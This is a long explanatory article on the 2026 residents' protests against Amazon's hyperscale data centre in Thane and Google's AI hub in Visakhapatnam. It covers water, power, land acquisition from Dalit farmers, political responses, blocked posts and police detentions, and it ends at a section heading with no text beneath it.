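# The 2026 protests against Amazon's data centre in Thane, near Mumbai, and Google's in Visakhapatnam

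## The two projects and why India wants them

Amazon plans a very large data centre in Thane, in western India, and Google plans one in Visakhapatnam, in the east. Residents of both cities protested against the plans in 2026. Hindustan Times counted the campaigns among the first organised protests in India against large data centres (article of 10 August, excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). People in both cities fear for their water and electricity, and those in Thane also object to having the site next to their homes. Both companies defend their plans. The national government and the two state governments want many more such projects.

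### What a hyperscale data centre is

A data centre is a building full of computers that run day and night, storing and processing data for many users. These computers stream videos and answer questions put to chatbots, for example. The industry calls the largest data centres "hyperscale", and companies such as Amazon and Google build them or have others build them. Amazon Web Services, the division behind the Thane project, rents computing to other organisations, and Amazon lists storage, databases and machine learning among the services.

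The industry measures a data centre's size by the most electricity it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW); 1 GW is 1,000 MW. A megawatt is a rate of use, so the phrase "megawatts a day", which appears in Indian coverage, is meaningless. Multiplying the rate by hours gives the amount used. The Thane data centre's 422 MW, drawn continuously for a year, would come to about 3.7 million megawatt-hours. Amazon says that its wind and solar projects in India generate over 4 million megawatt-hours a year, which it equates with the use of 1.3 million Indian homes. By that measure, Thane at full load would use as much electricity as 1.2 million homes. Actual use should be lower, since data centres seldom run at their maximum all year.

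Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat inside the building, and the operator has to remove it or the computers fail. Some cooling systems evaporate water. Others, including the one Amazon plans for Thane, are closed-loop, meaning that the same fluid circulates in sealed pipes and little or no water evaporates.

The power supply must also be continuous, because a server that loses power interrupts whatever its users were doing. So operators install diesel generators for when the grid fails. The Indian Express, citing the project's environmental impact assessment, reported that the Thane data centre would have 193 of them. Each would have to supply about 2.2 MW to carry the full 422 MW. Amazon says they will mostly run for brief midday tests.

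Companies usually give their water needs in KLD (thousand litres a day), while cities count their supply in MLD (million litres a day), so it is easy to be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The Indian Express mistakenly reported that the city would supply 115 MLD of treated sewage water for the Thane site's gardens; Amazon's own figure is 115 KLD. Money is counted in crores, or tens of millions, so Rs 45,000 crore is 450 billion rupees, roughly $5 billion at the exchange rate of late 2025.

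### Amazon's site in Thane

Thane is a separate city next to Mumbai, although foreign coverage sometimes places the project in Mumbai itself. Thane's own municipal corporation runs its water supply. Both cities belong to the Mumbai Metropolitan Region, along with Navi Mumbai, Kalyan-Dombivli and several others.

The site is in the Balkum area, where a chemical factory once employed people from nearby villages. The property developer Kalpataru bought nearly 70 acres from Clariant Chemicals and its subsidiary Color Chem in 2004 and 2010 for about Rs 300 crore, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon's data center unit has acquired a land parcel in Thane district*. In October 2022 Kalpataru sold most of the land to Amazon's Indian data centre company. Construction World's *Amazon Data Services buys Kalpataru's 54-acre plot for Rs 18.7 billion* put the price at just over Rs 1,870 crore, or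 about Rs 35 crore an acre, eight times what Kalpataru had paid per acre.

Homes already surrounded the land when it was sold. W.Media's *AWS Acquires Land In Thane For Building Data Center* (2022) quotes the seller, Kalpataru, describing it as prime city land "surrounded by residential complexes, malls". Kalpataru later developed expensive flats on part of the land it kept. The Indian Express counted at least eight schools and hospitals near the site, and one housing complex of around 3,000 flats shares a boundary wall with it. An official of the metropolitan region told the newspaper that Thane differs from most data centre sites in Mumbai and Navi Mumbai, which are in existing industrial estates with hardly any housing around them.

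Sources disagree on the area and cost of Amazon's Thane data centre. The Indian Express puts the area at 53 acres, Construction World at 54 and NDTV's *Protests Erupt Over Amazon's Rs 45,000-Crore Thane Data Centre* at 58, while residents cite nearly 55 from the environmental impact assessment. The difference in area does not affect the dispute. NDTV puts the cost at Rs 45,000 crore, and an India Today article that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) excerpted puts it at around Rs 47,000 crore.

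The cost is still uncertain, even though those two numbers are close. Rs 45,000 crore for 422 MW is about Rs 107 crore per megawatt. Amazon also plans a 473 MW data centre on 49 acres near Taloja, in the same region. Hindustan Times' *Amazon seeks environment nod to establish data centre near Taloja* put its cost at nearly Rs 4,000 crore, or about Rs 8.5 crore per megawatt. Two data centres of similar size from the same company should not differ in cost by a factor of twelve, so probably the Taloja figure covers only the buildings and their power equipment, and the Thane figure includes the computers. A third project in the region supports this reading. At Palava, the developer Lodha wants to build 1 GW of "power shells", buildings with electricity that tenants fill with their own machines. It expects to spend Rs 10,000 to 11,000 crore, or about Rs 10 crore per megawatt, according to Pisal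 in *Amazon Data Services India buys 10.6 acres of land in MMR*. If this reading is right, around nine-tenths of the advertised investment in Thane is for computing equipment.

Amazon's public page on the project gives no opening date. Baxtel, an industry directory, lists the site in its *Amazon* entry for Balkum as planned for 2027, with expansions through 2028. On 23 September 2025, Maharashtra's chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, laid a foundation stone by video link for an Amazon data centre, as part of an $8.3 billion plan for the state. Business Standard's *Fadnavis lays foundation for AWS data centre* (2025) does not mention Thane. By October 2026 workers had felled trees and left bare red earth.

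### Google's three sites around Visakhapatnam

Visakhapatnam, or Vizag, is a port in the state of Andhra Pradesh, on the other side of the country from Thane. Google's engineers first came to look at it in late 2024, according to Mint's *Inside Google's Vizag data centre*. On 14 October 2025 Google (2025) announced an "AI hub" there, with gigawatt-scale data centres, a landing point for undersea internet cables, and new power lines, clean generation and energy storage. The company said it would invest about $15 billion from 2026 to 2030. AFP, in The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026), called it Google's biggest AI hub outside the United States.

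Six days before Google's announcement, the state approved the data centres at a lower value, about $10 billion (Rs 87,520 crore), according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Google Gets Andhra Nod for $10 Billion Vizag Data Center Cluster*. Google's announcement does not include a breakdown that would explain the difference. The state's figure works out to about Rs 88 crore per megawatt, close to the Thane estimate.

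Google holds none of the land. Its subsidiary Raiden Infotech India asked the state to allot all of it to Adani Infra, part of the Adani group, one of India's largest conglomerates. The state agreed in an order of 2 December 2025, NDTV reported. Adani Infra then set up three wholly owned companies, one for each site, which The News Minute lists in *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*. The original acreage comes from The Week's *Google's Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025) and the present acreage from Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Okays Lease of Land in Vizag*.

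| Site | Adani company | Acres, October 2025 | Acres, August 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adavivaram and Mudasarlova | Vizag Hyperscale Data Centre Park | 120 | 160, plus 5.84 newly approved | Lease |
| Tarluvada | Vizag Mega Data Centre Park | 200 | 266.6 | Sale |
| Rambilli, in neighbouring Anakapalli district | Vizag Rambilli Data Centre Park | 160 | 159.8 | Sale |

The total land for Google's project has grown from 480 acres to about 592, roughly eleven times the size of the Thane site. Many reports still use an earlier total of 601.4 acres, from before the state checked the Rambilli site on the ground and cut it by 15 acres.

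AdaniConneX, the Adani group's data centre business, and Nxtra, which belongs to the telephone company Airtel, will lead construction of the buildings and the infrastructure that connects them. Google will put its own computing systems inside.

The state's approval of October 2025 lists all three locations. A year later, *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reported that a Google executive, Alexander Smith, described the hub as spread across three campuses. Google's announcement gives one gigawatt for the whole hub and does not divide it among the sites, so it is unclear how much of each campus the company will fill. The Adani companies for Tarluvada and Rambilli each proposed a 1 GW data centre when they applied for environmental clearance, the permit that large projects in India need. The News Minute put the combined power requirement of those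 two sites at about 1,626 MW, which excludes Adavivaram. The extra capacity could be for later phases or for other customers.

Construction began on 28 April 2026, when the chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, laid the foundation stone at Tarluvada, a farming village among hills about 30 kilometres from the city. Reported opening dates range from July to September 2028. Inc42's *Google To Invest $10 Bn To Establish Data Centre Cluster In Visakhapatnam* gave July. At the ceremony, Naidu said he expected September, according to Jacob in *Google begins work on $15 bn AI hub in Vizag*. On 12 November 2026 he named 15 August, India's Independence Day, according to Aruna (2026) in *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*. Smith spoke only of a first phase opening in 2028, so the hub may not be finished when it is inaugurated.

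### What India hopes to gain

Prime Minister Narendra Modi wants India to host "the whole world's data". According to a Reuters report that Arab News carried in October 2026, India cannot for now match the most advanced AI models of the United States and China, and its older business of doing back-office work for foreign companies is losing its appeal. The report described Modi's ambition as a bet that owning AI's physical infrastructure might prove just as valuable. Amazon plans to invest $21 billion by 2030, Microsoft $20.5 billion over four years, and Google $15 billion. Governments have offered tax holidays, cheap land and other incentives.

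At Google's announcement, the national IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the hub would serve the government's AI programme and asked the industry to retrain Indian IT workers. He later described three undersea cables that will land at Visakhapatnam: one to Australia and across the Pacific to the United States, one through West Asia and Europe, and one around the Cape of Good Hope. India's existing cables come ashore mainly around Mumbai and Chennai, so landing cables at Visakhapatnam would make the country less dependent on those two cities.

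Google's case for local computing is based on its uses inside India. Smith said that an eye hospital already uses AI to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and that hundreds of hospitals could offer the same screening with more computing capacity. Smith also mentioned voice tools in India's 22 official languages and less buffering on YouTube. These benefits are plausible, but Google has not quantified them. The only economic estimate in its announcement, from a study Google commissioned, is a gain of at least $15 billion in US GDP.

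India starts from a small base. The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, whose figures Pisal reported in June 2026, counted 1.6 GW of data centres in operation, with another 3.1 GW under construction or planned. The world has about 40 to 50 GW. Thane alone would therefore equal about a quarter of everything now running in India, and Google's advertised gigawatt more than 60 per cent. (Firms count capacity in different ways, so these proportions are rough. Jeet Adani, a director of the Adani group, put the national total at 1.3 GW in April.)

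The Mumbai Metropolitan Region has 49 per cent of India's present data-centre capacity, according to a July 2026 report by Rubix Data Sciences cited by The Indian Express. It has at least 76 data centres, and operators like it for its undersea cables, dense fibre network and nearby businesses. Its lead looks likely to last. In the third quarter of 2026, the consultancy Knight Frank examined 80 planned facilities in seven Indian markets and found that 34 were in Mumbai, according to Ramnani's *Mumbai, Hyderabad lead India's shift towards larger data centres*. Across the seven markets, the number of proposed facilities above 100 MW rose from 15 in 2025 to 27. Amazon's Thane project is 422 MW.

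The states compete for data centres, and their targets far exceed what companies have begun to build. Andhra Pradesh aims to host 6 GW of capacity by 2029, according to IndBiz (2025), an Indian government site. That is nearly four times the capacity operating in all of India today, and about twice what Cushman & Wakefield counts as under construction or planned. In Maharashtra, Fadnavis announced in 2026 that the state had signed memoranda of understanding for data centres worth more than $300 billion. These memoranda do not oblige anyone to spend. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together plan to invest less than a fifth of that sum in all of India.

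## How the protest in Thane began and grew

### From hopes of jobs to a petition

Villagers in Balkum were glad when they first heard that Amazon was coming. The chemical factory that once stood on the site had closed over health concerns, and thousands of people had lost their income, according to Rohidas Patil, a farmer who lives next to the boundary wall. Patil told The Indian Express that people hoped Amazon would create jobs. They found out only in 2025 that it was planning a hyperscale data centre. Residents then began to read about data centres and the protests against them in other countries.

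The plan was public by 2022, when the trade publication W.Media mentioned a data centre in its headline about the land sale. Amazon says that its environmental documents have been on a government website since the day it applied for clearance, and that English and local-language newspapers published notice of the approval. But Tushar Shetty, an engineer, did not know about the plan when he bought a 21st-floor flat overlooking the site in about May 2026. He told Reuters, in the October report that Arab News carried, that he would not have bought the flat if he had known.

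Organised opposition began in June 2026. On 19 June Jitendra Awhad, a member of the state assembly, held a press conference against the project, according to PSU Watch's *NCP (SP) opposes data centre project in Thane*. Awhad belongs to the Nationalist Congress Party (Sharad Pawar), or NCP (SP), one of Maharashtra's opposition parties. He complained of too little public consultation and said that a city short of water could not spare 12 million litres a day for a data centre. (That is nearly a hundred times what Amazon says it will use.)

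Two days later an online petition appeared, *Save Thane from Amazon Data Centre*. It repeated the figure of 12 million litres, specifying recycled water, and added objections about noise, heat and the nearby schools and hospitals. Signatures rose from 36 to 2,006, though people can sign such petitions wherever they live. The petition asks the authorities to halt work until they have examined residents' concerns, but does not ask Amazon to move. It also complains of the "apparent absence of a publicly known" environmental impact assessment before work began. If Amazon's account is right, the assessment was public, but few people in Thane knew of it.

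The main residents' group, Wake Up Thanekar (a Thanekar is a person from Thane), introduced itself at a press conference the same month. Dodmani (2026), in *We Are Genuinely Working to Raise Issues*, named five organisers, among them Dayanand Nene and Rajesh Kadam. Their complaint was then much broader than Amazon. They accused the municipal corporation of carrying out big projects without telling the public, and said that unchecked construction was ruining the city. The group calls itself non-political, by which it means that it has members from every party. Nene, who heads another residents' association and lives in a different part of Thane, has led the protests against the data centre.

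Newspapers give different accounts of what turned the group's attention to Amazon. According to Hindustan Times' *Protests in Visakhapatnam, Thane against mega data centres over water, public resources*, residents had learnt that data centres count as essential services, and feared that this one would get water and electricity first in a shortage. The Indian Express says the movement formed around the question of how anyone could permit a hyperscale data centre in the middle of a city. Each account may be true of different people. The figure of 12 million litres probably mattered at least as much, since Awhad, the petition and the July protesters all cited it, and many homes in Thane already depend on water tankers.

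### July: two letters, a meeting and a human chain

The organisers told NDTV that Wake Up Thanekar wrote to Amazon in June and received only a public statement in return. Naresh Mhaske, who represents Thane in the national parliament, then took up the cause. His party, the Shiv Sena, is part of Maharashtra's ruling alliance, and the party's leader, Eknath Shinde, is the state's deputy chief minister.

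ThePrint's *Thane MP demands suspension of construction activity for upcoming data centre project* (2026) reported on 7 July that Mhaske had written two letters to the municipal commissioner. In one, he asked for an inquiry into residents' claims that workers had felled more trees than the city allowed. In the other, he asked for a complete halt to construction. He also wanted independent experts to review every permission, a public hearing, and a joint meeting of residents, experts and elected representatives. He said there was "absolutely no transparency" about how the project would benefit local people or how many it would employ.

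Amazon publicly rejected the allegations the next day, according to Sayyed (2026), in *Thane*. It said it had a valid permit for the trees and the necessary environmental clearances, would have its own substation, and would use no water for cooling. In the reply as Sayyed reported it, Amazon did not address the request for a hearing.

Shortly before the protest of 18 July, Amazon's representatives met residents, with the municipal commissioner, Saurabh Rao, present. One of the residents, Megha Shetty, said they had consulted experts before asking their questions, according to Aaj Tak's *हीट आइलैंड बनने का खतरा*. The residents left dissatisfied, and NDTV reported that they still wanted answers about water, electricity and the combined effect of the project once its second phase was running.

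On Saturday 18 July, residents formed a silent human chain outside the site, carrying placards and banners and wearing "Wake Up Thanekar" T-shirts. Most came from Balkum, Kolshet and Dhokali, according to *Mass protest erupts over Amazon's data centre plan near Mumbai* (Senjo, 2026), an edited version of a report by the Press Trust of India news agency. The protesters included village representatives and flat owners, who spoke of heavy lorries, jammed roads and a high-security enclave in the middle of their neighbourhood.

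Nobody seems to have counted the crowd. Senjo reported "several hundred" people, while The Indian Express and NDTV reported "hundreds". The Wire also reported "hundreds", but it took its account from the Press Trust of India, so it does not add independent confirmation. An article covering both cities gives a lower figure of just over 100, but the extracts in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *India* (2026) make clear that this refers to the protest in Visakhapatnam on 19 July.

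Several hundred people came, a good turnout for a neighbourhood protest. But far more must live in Lodha Luxuria, the 3,000-flat complex next to the site, so the turnout doesn't show what most of the neighbours think.

### What the protesters want

Most of the protesters want Amazon to build its data centre somewhere else. Anuradha Rode, the secretary of Lodha Luxuria, said that it belongs in a technology park or industrial zone, "not 40 meters from our bedroom windows". "We are not ...", she said, according to Free Press Journal's *Amazon Defends Balkum Hyperscale Data Centre As Thanekars Demand Its Relocation*. She presumably means the zoning of this plot, since she is asking for an industrial zone. Jatin Kothare, a social worker in the campaign, told The Indian Express that the group does not oppose AI centres as such. Nene and Sadhana Pradhan, another of the campaign's leaders, have made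 the same distinction.

Maharashtra could meet the protesters' main demand and still keep the investment, which makes their case easier to accept. There are precedents in nearby Navi Mumbai. At least ten data centres already operate in one belt of industrial land there, an official told The Indian Express, and together they draw more than 500 MW. The Thane project would need less than that.

Relocation would protect the people of Balkum from noise, heat and generator exhaust, but it would do much less about water and electricity if the new site relied on the same strained supplies. People living near the new site might well protest too. Residents who mainly fear for Thane's water therefore have more reason to care about where the data centre gets its water than where it stands. The campaign has not always distinguished objections to the location from objections to the water supply.

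Sharad Agarwal, who runs Sify Infinit Spaces, an operator of 14 data centres in India, has lent support to the argument about location. In September he said, "I will never set up a data center in a residential area". He thinks that a data centre near homes may run short of power and water in a shortage, so his concern is for the data centre rather than the neighbours' comfort. Although Agarwal is a competitor of sorts, his remark is awkward for Amazon because it suggests that other companies do not regard a site like Balkum as normal.

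The campaign has some more modest demands as well. After the meeting with Amazon, Wake Up Thanekar submitted a five-page document with 22 questions and 10 written submissions. Hindustan Times reported that the questions went to both the company and the municipal corporation. Amazon's public fact page deals with some of the same points:

| What residents asked for | What Amazon has said publicly |
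|---|---|
| Whether the required notices of the environmental clearance appeared | Yes, in English and local-language newspapers |
| Whether key water and sewerage approvals came before construction | It has all the required approvals; it gives no dates for these |
| The water supply agreement with the municipal corporation | Its expected water use, but not the agreement |
| A study of the heat reaching nearby homes and Thane Creek | The heat will not affect air temperature nearby; it cites no study |
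| The power demand | A dedicated connection to the transmission grid; no figure |
| The combined effect once the second phase is running | Nothing |
| At least one public information meeting for Balkum Pada, Majiwada and nearby areas | Nothing |

Amazon or the municipal corporation could meet most of these requests in a day. Both should have the water agreement, and the power demand is already in the project's environmental impact assessment. A public meeting would cost almost nothing. Only the heat study would take real work, unless Amazon already has one, in which case publishing it would help the company.

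Nene went further than the questionnaire and wrote to the chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, asking for the state cabinet to review the project and cancel its layout permissions. If the government agreed, Amazon could not build on the site as planned.

### The opposition parties join in

On 8 September hundreds of residents, including elderly people, gathered beside the site again. Some held placards that read "Data centers are energy vampires". Vasudha Shetty, 62, had bought a flat nearby for a quiet retirement, and told Reuters she would move if the data centre went ahead. Vidya Kadam, 68, who has lived in the area for 30 years, promised to "do whatever it takes to stop it". The only crowd figure is again "hundreds", which is too rough to show whether the protests had grown or shrunk since July.

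Aaditya Thackeray joined the protesters the same month. A former state environment minister, he is a leader of the Shiv Sena (UBT), which split from Shinde's Shiv Sena in 2022 and is now in opposition. Thackeray said he had no objection to data centres, only to building one in the middle of a city. He suggested using a large bungalow in Dare, Shinde's ancestral village, instead, as Patrika's *ठाणे में नहीं, दरे गांव के बड़े बंगले में बना दो* reported.

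Thackeray also accused two local assembly members, an MP and four councillors of ignoring the problem. If the MP he meant was Mhaske, this was unfair, because Mhaske had asked for a stay two months earlier. Thackeray then promised that his party would move the project out of Thane if it came to power, but that may be too late. Maharashtra last elected its assembly in November 2024, so the next election is not due until late 2029. Baxtel expects the data centre to open in 2027, and a government would find it far harder to remove a working data centre than to stop its construction.

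On 21 October, Sanjay Raut, an opposition MP from Thackeray's party, wrote to Fadnavis asking him to freeze the project until the state had a policy on data centres. According to Prokerala's *Sanjay Raut urges CM Fadnavis to freeze Thane data centre project* (2026), he also asked the government to publish every approval, explain which permissions were still valid and which had lapsed, and bring residents together with the developers, the city and the water and power suppliers.

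Thackeray's own letter to Fadnavis followed within days. The Indian Express's *Water, power, heat* dates it 22 October, while Hindustan Times' *Aaditya demands stay on Thane data centre* reports that he wrote on Saturday the 24th. Perhaps he dated it Thursday and posted it online two days later. He asked for a stay on the project until the report of the Kakodkar committee, which the state had just set up to study the effects of data centres. He also wanted local organisations to have seats on the committee, and asked why the project could not go to a state industrial zone meant for the most polluting industries.

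A stay was a much smaller request than relocation. The committee has three months to report, and the government had appointed it about ten days before the letter, according to *Aditya Thackeray Seeks Stay On Amazon Data Centre* (Shrivastava, 2026). If the committee kept to its deadline, a stay would have lasted until about mid-January 2027. Without one, Amazon can keep building while the experts consider whether such data centres cause harm.

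Mhaske and Raut belong to rival parties, but both want work to stop, independent experts to examine the project, and officials to meet residents. They differ in whom they hold responsible. Mhaske complained to the municipal commissioner, while Raut and Thackeray wrote to the chief minister, whose government has made data centres a priority. The opposition can blame that government more easily than Mhaske can as a member of the ruling alliance. All of them have an interest in pleasing voters in Thane, so their support is better evidence that the protest is popular than that its claims are correct.

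The dispute was still going on in November. Financial Express' *Reality check for data centres* used Thane and Visakhapatnam as its examples of local resistance to the industry's expansion. Mukherjee's (2026) *Amazon workers protest over low wages, short-term contracts in 25 cities* reports that 31 organisations joined a protest in Thane against Amazon and data centres on 27 November. The protest was part of Make Amazon Pay, a yearly international campaign. The Amazon India Workers Union organised the campaign's events in India. Mukherjee does not name the 31 organisations or estimate the size of the crowd.

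That day's campaign had different aims from the residents'. It was mainly about low wages, short contracts and safety in warehouses, and the union's president also accused Amazon of threatening India's control over its own data. Moving the data centre to an industrial zone would satisfy Rode and her neighbours but would not help warehouse workers on short contracts.

### How Amazon has dealt with its neighbours

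Amazon has put more effort into rebutting the residents than into talking to them. By the time of the July protest it had issued what Free Press Journal called "myth-busters", and its fact page on the project begins by mentioning "recent false claims". Some of the claims look wrong or exaggerated, and Amazon is entitled to correct them, but the page doesn't invite residents to a meeting. Amazon also concedes there that it bases its water permit applications on early designs that can change, so residents who relied on official documents had some excuse for being confused.

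The company also says that in Thane it is teaching science and technology to 900 students in nine schools, training more than 200 young people in computing, and providing meals for over 2,000 students. It has put $1.2 million into cleaning up Thane Creek, which is about 0.02 per cent of the reported cost of the data centre. These may well be good programmes, but describing them does not answer any of the 22 questions.

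Reuters reported in October that, according to a person familiar with Amazon's planning, the company was not overly worried, because government officials had indicated that the protests would pass. "For now there is no other option but to live with protests," the person said. The person also said that Amazon was planning community outreach on noise, water and power.

This is one unnamed person's account of what other unnamed people said, so it should not carry too much weight. The chief minister's office did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The account is consistent with Amazon's public conduct, as the company has defended the project without offering to delay or move it.

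Amazon acted differently in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. It paused a 2024 proposal for three facilities there after people raised concerns about noise and how close the facilities would be to their homes. The company said it wanted more time to engage with the community. People in Thane have the same concerns, and more than 1,000 of those living near the site say there was no meaningful consultation.

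A pause would cost Amazon more in Thane than in Virginia, where the facilities were still a proposal when it paused them. By the time residents organised in Thane, it had owned the land for almost four years and already had environmental clearance. But this does not explain why it could not hold a public meeting.

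## How the protest in Visakhapatnam began and grew

### The farmers of Tarluvada and the first warnings

The dispute in Tarluvada began in mid-2025, when officials offered to survey the land of about 50 Dalit families and correct their title papers. Dalits are at the bottom of the caste system and few own land, but the state had given these families their plots in the 1970s. The families had been asking for corrections for decades, so they agreed. Officials later told them that a company wanted the land, and they learnt from other villagers that it was Google. Two of the farmers, Pyla Kondamma and Relli Ramakrishna, gave this account in BehanBox's *The Data Center Has Taken Everything*.

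The families refused to give up the land at first. They suggested that the company take about 100 acres of vacant land instead of their 200 acres. Officials answered that the state could take the land back whenever it needed it, and that anyone who held out would also lose the compensation. Fifteen families gave in early and the rest followed. The families also campaigned for replacement land, holding sit-ins and repeatedly visiting government offices. Kondamma says officials promised them small plots, a contract job for each household and a shop, but that they have received only cash, and not the full amount.

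The first public warning came on 18 October 2025, four days after Google's announcement. The Human Rights Forum, a civil rights organisation active in Andhra Pradesh and neighbouring Telangana, called the project "a looming environmental and economic disaster". It expected the data centres to take water from residents, strain the grid and do little for the local economy, according to The Siasat Daily's *Activists raise alarm over 'Google-Adani' data center in AP*. It also thought that Google had turned to poorer countries because opposition had recently made it drop plans in Indianapolis and Berlin. But Google's engineers first looked at Visakhapatnam in late 2024, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The warning about water is also out of date, because the forum assumed that a hot climate would require water-intensive cooling, and Google has since said that it will cool with air.

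The forum also objected to Google itself, which no change to the data centres' design would resolve. In the same statement, it condemned the company's computing contracts with the Israeli military, according to The News Minute's *HRF calls Vizag Google-Adani data centre a ‘looming environmental disaster’*.

In December the forum and another group, the United Forum for RTI Campaign, demanded that the state publish its agreement with Google, according to The Hindu's *Make public details of MoU with Google on data centre in Vizag* (2025). Officials had refused an application to see the agreement, citing confidentiality, although India has a Right to Information Act. Ten months after the demand, protesters were still asking for the details.

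### From the foundation stone to the streets

On 27 April 2026, the day before Chief Minister Naidu laid the foundation stone, the Human Rights Forum called for the immediate suspension of the environmental clearances for Tarluvada and Rambilli. Groundxero's *Environmental Clearances to Vizag Data Centre Parks Face Rights Group Criticism* (2026) reported that the forum wanted full environmental impact assessments and public hearings in all the affected villages. The state had put both projects in a category that requires neither, so residents, the forum said, had no formal opportunity to ask questions or record their concerns. According to The News Minute, the forum also complained that the companies had submitted the same template for both sites.

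Members of the forum visited the Adavivaram site on 18 May. They said they were shocked that tree clearing had already begun and demanded an immediate halt, according to The News Minute. The state approved that site as well. On 12 June, the Human Rights Forum's *Rescind Environmental Clearance for Vizag Hyperscale Data Center at Adavivaram-Mudasarlova* called for the approval to be suspended.

By then Dalit farmers and people in the city had begun to hold small protests and public meetings, according to Arab News' *Local fears mount as construction begins on Google’s India AI hub* (2026). V. S. Krishna, who coordinates the forum's work in Visakhapatnam, told the newspaper that there was "a lot of anger" and that the public had no information about where the water and power would come from. This was an exaggeration, because the clearance documents from April name a state department as the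 water supplier and the state's transmission company as the source of power, though few residents are likely to have read them.

The first sizeable street protest in the city that newspapers reported took place on Sunday 19 July, the day after the human chain in Thane. More than 100 people took part, according to a news report excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. hmtv's *Visakhapatnam*, a Telugu-language report, calls what seems to be the same march "massive". It describes young people and environmental groups walking from a Kali temple to a statue of Bhagat Singh, a revolutionary whom the British hanged in 1931. They chanted that they wanted a green Visakhapatnam, not data centres. They also called for a public consultation, studies of the environmental and social effects, and fair compensation for the farmers of Tarluvada.

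Children joined marches that summer. Social media posts showed banners reading "We cannot drink DATA" and marchers painting handcuffs on Google's logo, according to *Google’s $19 billion India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The slogan fits data centres that cool with water better than it fits Google's.

At a public meeting on 2 August, which Reuters attended, activists planned door-to-door visits and protests on the beach. Raja Rama Mohan Roy, the founder of the environmental group Green Visakha, presented statistics on the city's water shortage. "Development should not be at the cost of livelihood of the people," he said.

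### Who is protesting, and against whom

Thane's campaign has one main organisation, Wake Up Thanekar. In Visakhapatnam several groups work side by side, and they want different things.

| Who | Background | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| Families at Tarluvada | Dalit farmers who gave up their land | Replacement land, full payment and the promised jobs |
| Human Rights Forum | Civil rights organisation | Suspension of the clearances, then full assessments and public hearings |
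| Green Visakha | Environmental organisation | Cancellation of all permissions for AI data centres in Visakhapatnam and Anakapalli districts; publication of the agreements |
| Jal Biradari ("Water Community") | Activist group | Protection of the city's water, through a case in the state's High Court |
| Stop Vizag Data Centers | Civic campaign | A halt to hill cutting and land clearing; one study of all the projects together |
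| Left parties, including the Communist Party of India (Marxist) | Political parties | Support for the people who lost land |
| E. A. S. Sarma | Retired civil servant, once India's power secretary | Appraisal by the national environment ministry, with work on hold until then |

The farmers could settle with the state more easily than the others. Kondamma said that they would gladly have given their land for a hospital, school or college. Another farmer, Chandala Sadamma, told AFP, "Some company came and, without showing any respect, they took the land" (*'Struggling with water scarcity': Google faces backlash over data centre in Vizag*, The New Indian Express, 2026). If the state handed over the plots and jobs, it would meet much of what the families have asked for, and Google could still build as planned. But Kondamma also worries about noise and water, and such a settlement would do nothing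 for city residents who share those worries.

Most of the city groups oppose other companies' data centres as well as Google's. Stop Dirty Data Centers' *Oppose Setting up of 6.5 GW AI Data Centers in Visakhapatnam* lists 14 projects, one since cancelled, with a total capacity of 8 GW. The three Google sites account for about 2.5 GW, less than a third. The largest single project is Reliance's 1.5 GW one in Bhogapuram, in a neighbouring district. ReNew, an Indian renewable energy company, plans 1 GW, and Tata Consultancy Services plans another 1 GW with OpenAI. Sify plans two smaller data centres with Meta.

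The campaigners' total includes planned data centres, many of which may never be built. In September 2026, only the three Google sites had both environmental clearances and construction under way, according to The News Minute's *At Vizag people’s convention on AI data centres*. But the length of the list is a good reason for the joint study that Stop Vizag Data Centers wants, because officials who consider each data centre alone might find it tolerable even if the city could not supply them all.

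The campaign's petition had about 16,000 signatures by mid-August, according to *Vizag's Data Centre Boom*, an article on the advocacy site Savage Minds. That is eight times as many as the petition in Thane. The article says the signatures came within a month, which is probably wrong, because the Human Rights Forum had shared a petition with what appears to be the same title by 1 June. As in Thane, the signatories may live anywhere.

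### Blocked posts, detentions and the beach

Early on, the Human Rights Forum posted a link to the petition on X, with a video alleging environmental violations. X then told the forum that police in Guntur, another city in Andhra Pradesh, claimed the post broke Indian law, The News Minute reported on 1 June.

Several Instagram posts became unavailable in India at about the same time, including two by the forum and a video by Malla Gnanesh, a Visakhapatnam creator, about land clearing near Adavivaram. According to Sakshi Post's *Chandrababu Mark Gag on Social Media! Vizag Data Centre Sparks Environmental Outcry*, screenshots showed that the platform cited a notice under section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act. Under that provision, a platform that ignores an official removal notice can lose its legal protection for what users post, so it has a strong reason to comply before questioning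 the notice. The Environmental Reporting Collective, an international network of journalists, said that Meta had also blocked the collective's video after a government notice.

Sakshi Post belongs to a media group founded by Naidu's main political rival, so its headline blaming him deserves some caution. But there is good evidence of the blocking itself. The News Minute's *HRF condemns Vizag police curbs on campaigns against hyperscale data centres* (2026) also reported that Meta had restricted critical posts, including a video about the alleged displacement of Dalit residents.

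On 27 July police detained leaders of left parties who were on their way to meet farmers in Tarluvada. A photograph that the Communist Party of India (Marxist) posted on Facebook shows officers carrying a man away beside a milestone 2.4 kilometres from the village. Savage Minds describes arrests of left leaders and other activists who were also going to meet farmers, but dates them to 6 August. The earlier date is more likely, because The News Minute gives it in the caption to the party's photograph, and a few days after 6 August the Human Rights Forum wrote that the detentions had happened "over the past several weeks". There may have been more than one incident. The News Minute describes detentions rather than arrests and mentions no charges.

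Green Visakha then called a procession along the beach road for the evening of Sunday 9 August, the anniversary of the Quit India movement against British rule. The police refused permission. About 20 to 25 people came to the Bhagat Singh statue anyway to hand out leaflets, and officers told them to disperse. The group agreed but wanted a photograph together first. A sub-inspector told them to take it anywhere except in front of the statue, according to Human Rights Forum's *Police Obstruction of Peaceful Assembly Against Data Centers is an Affront*.

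This account comes entirely from the protesters. The News Minute attributes its version to the forum and includes no reply from the police, who do not seem to have published one. The police might have had an ordinary reason to keep a procession off a busy seafront on a Sunday evening, but sending away 25 people with leaflets is much harder to explain, particularly if, as hmtv's report suggests, a far larger march had ended at the same statue three weeks earlier.

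### From a convention to the ballot box

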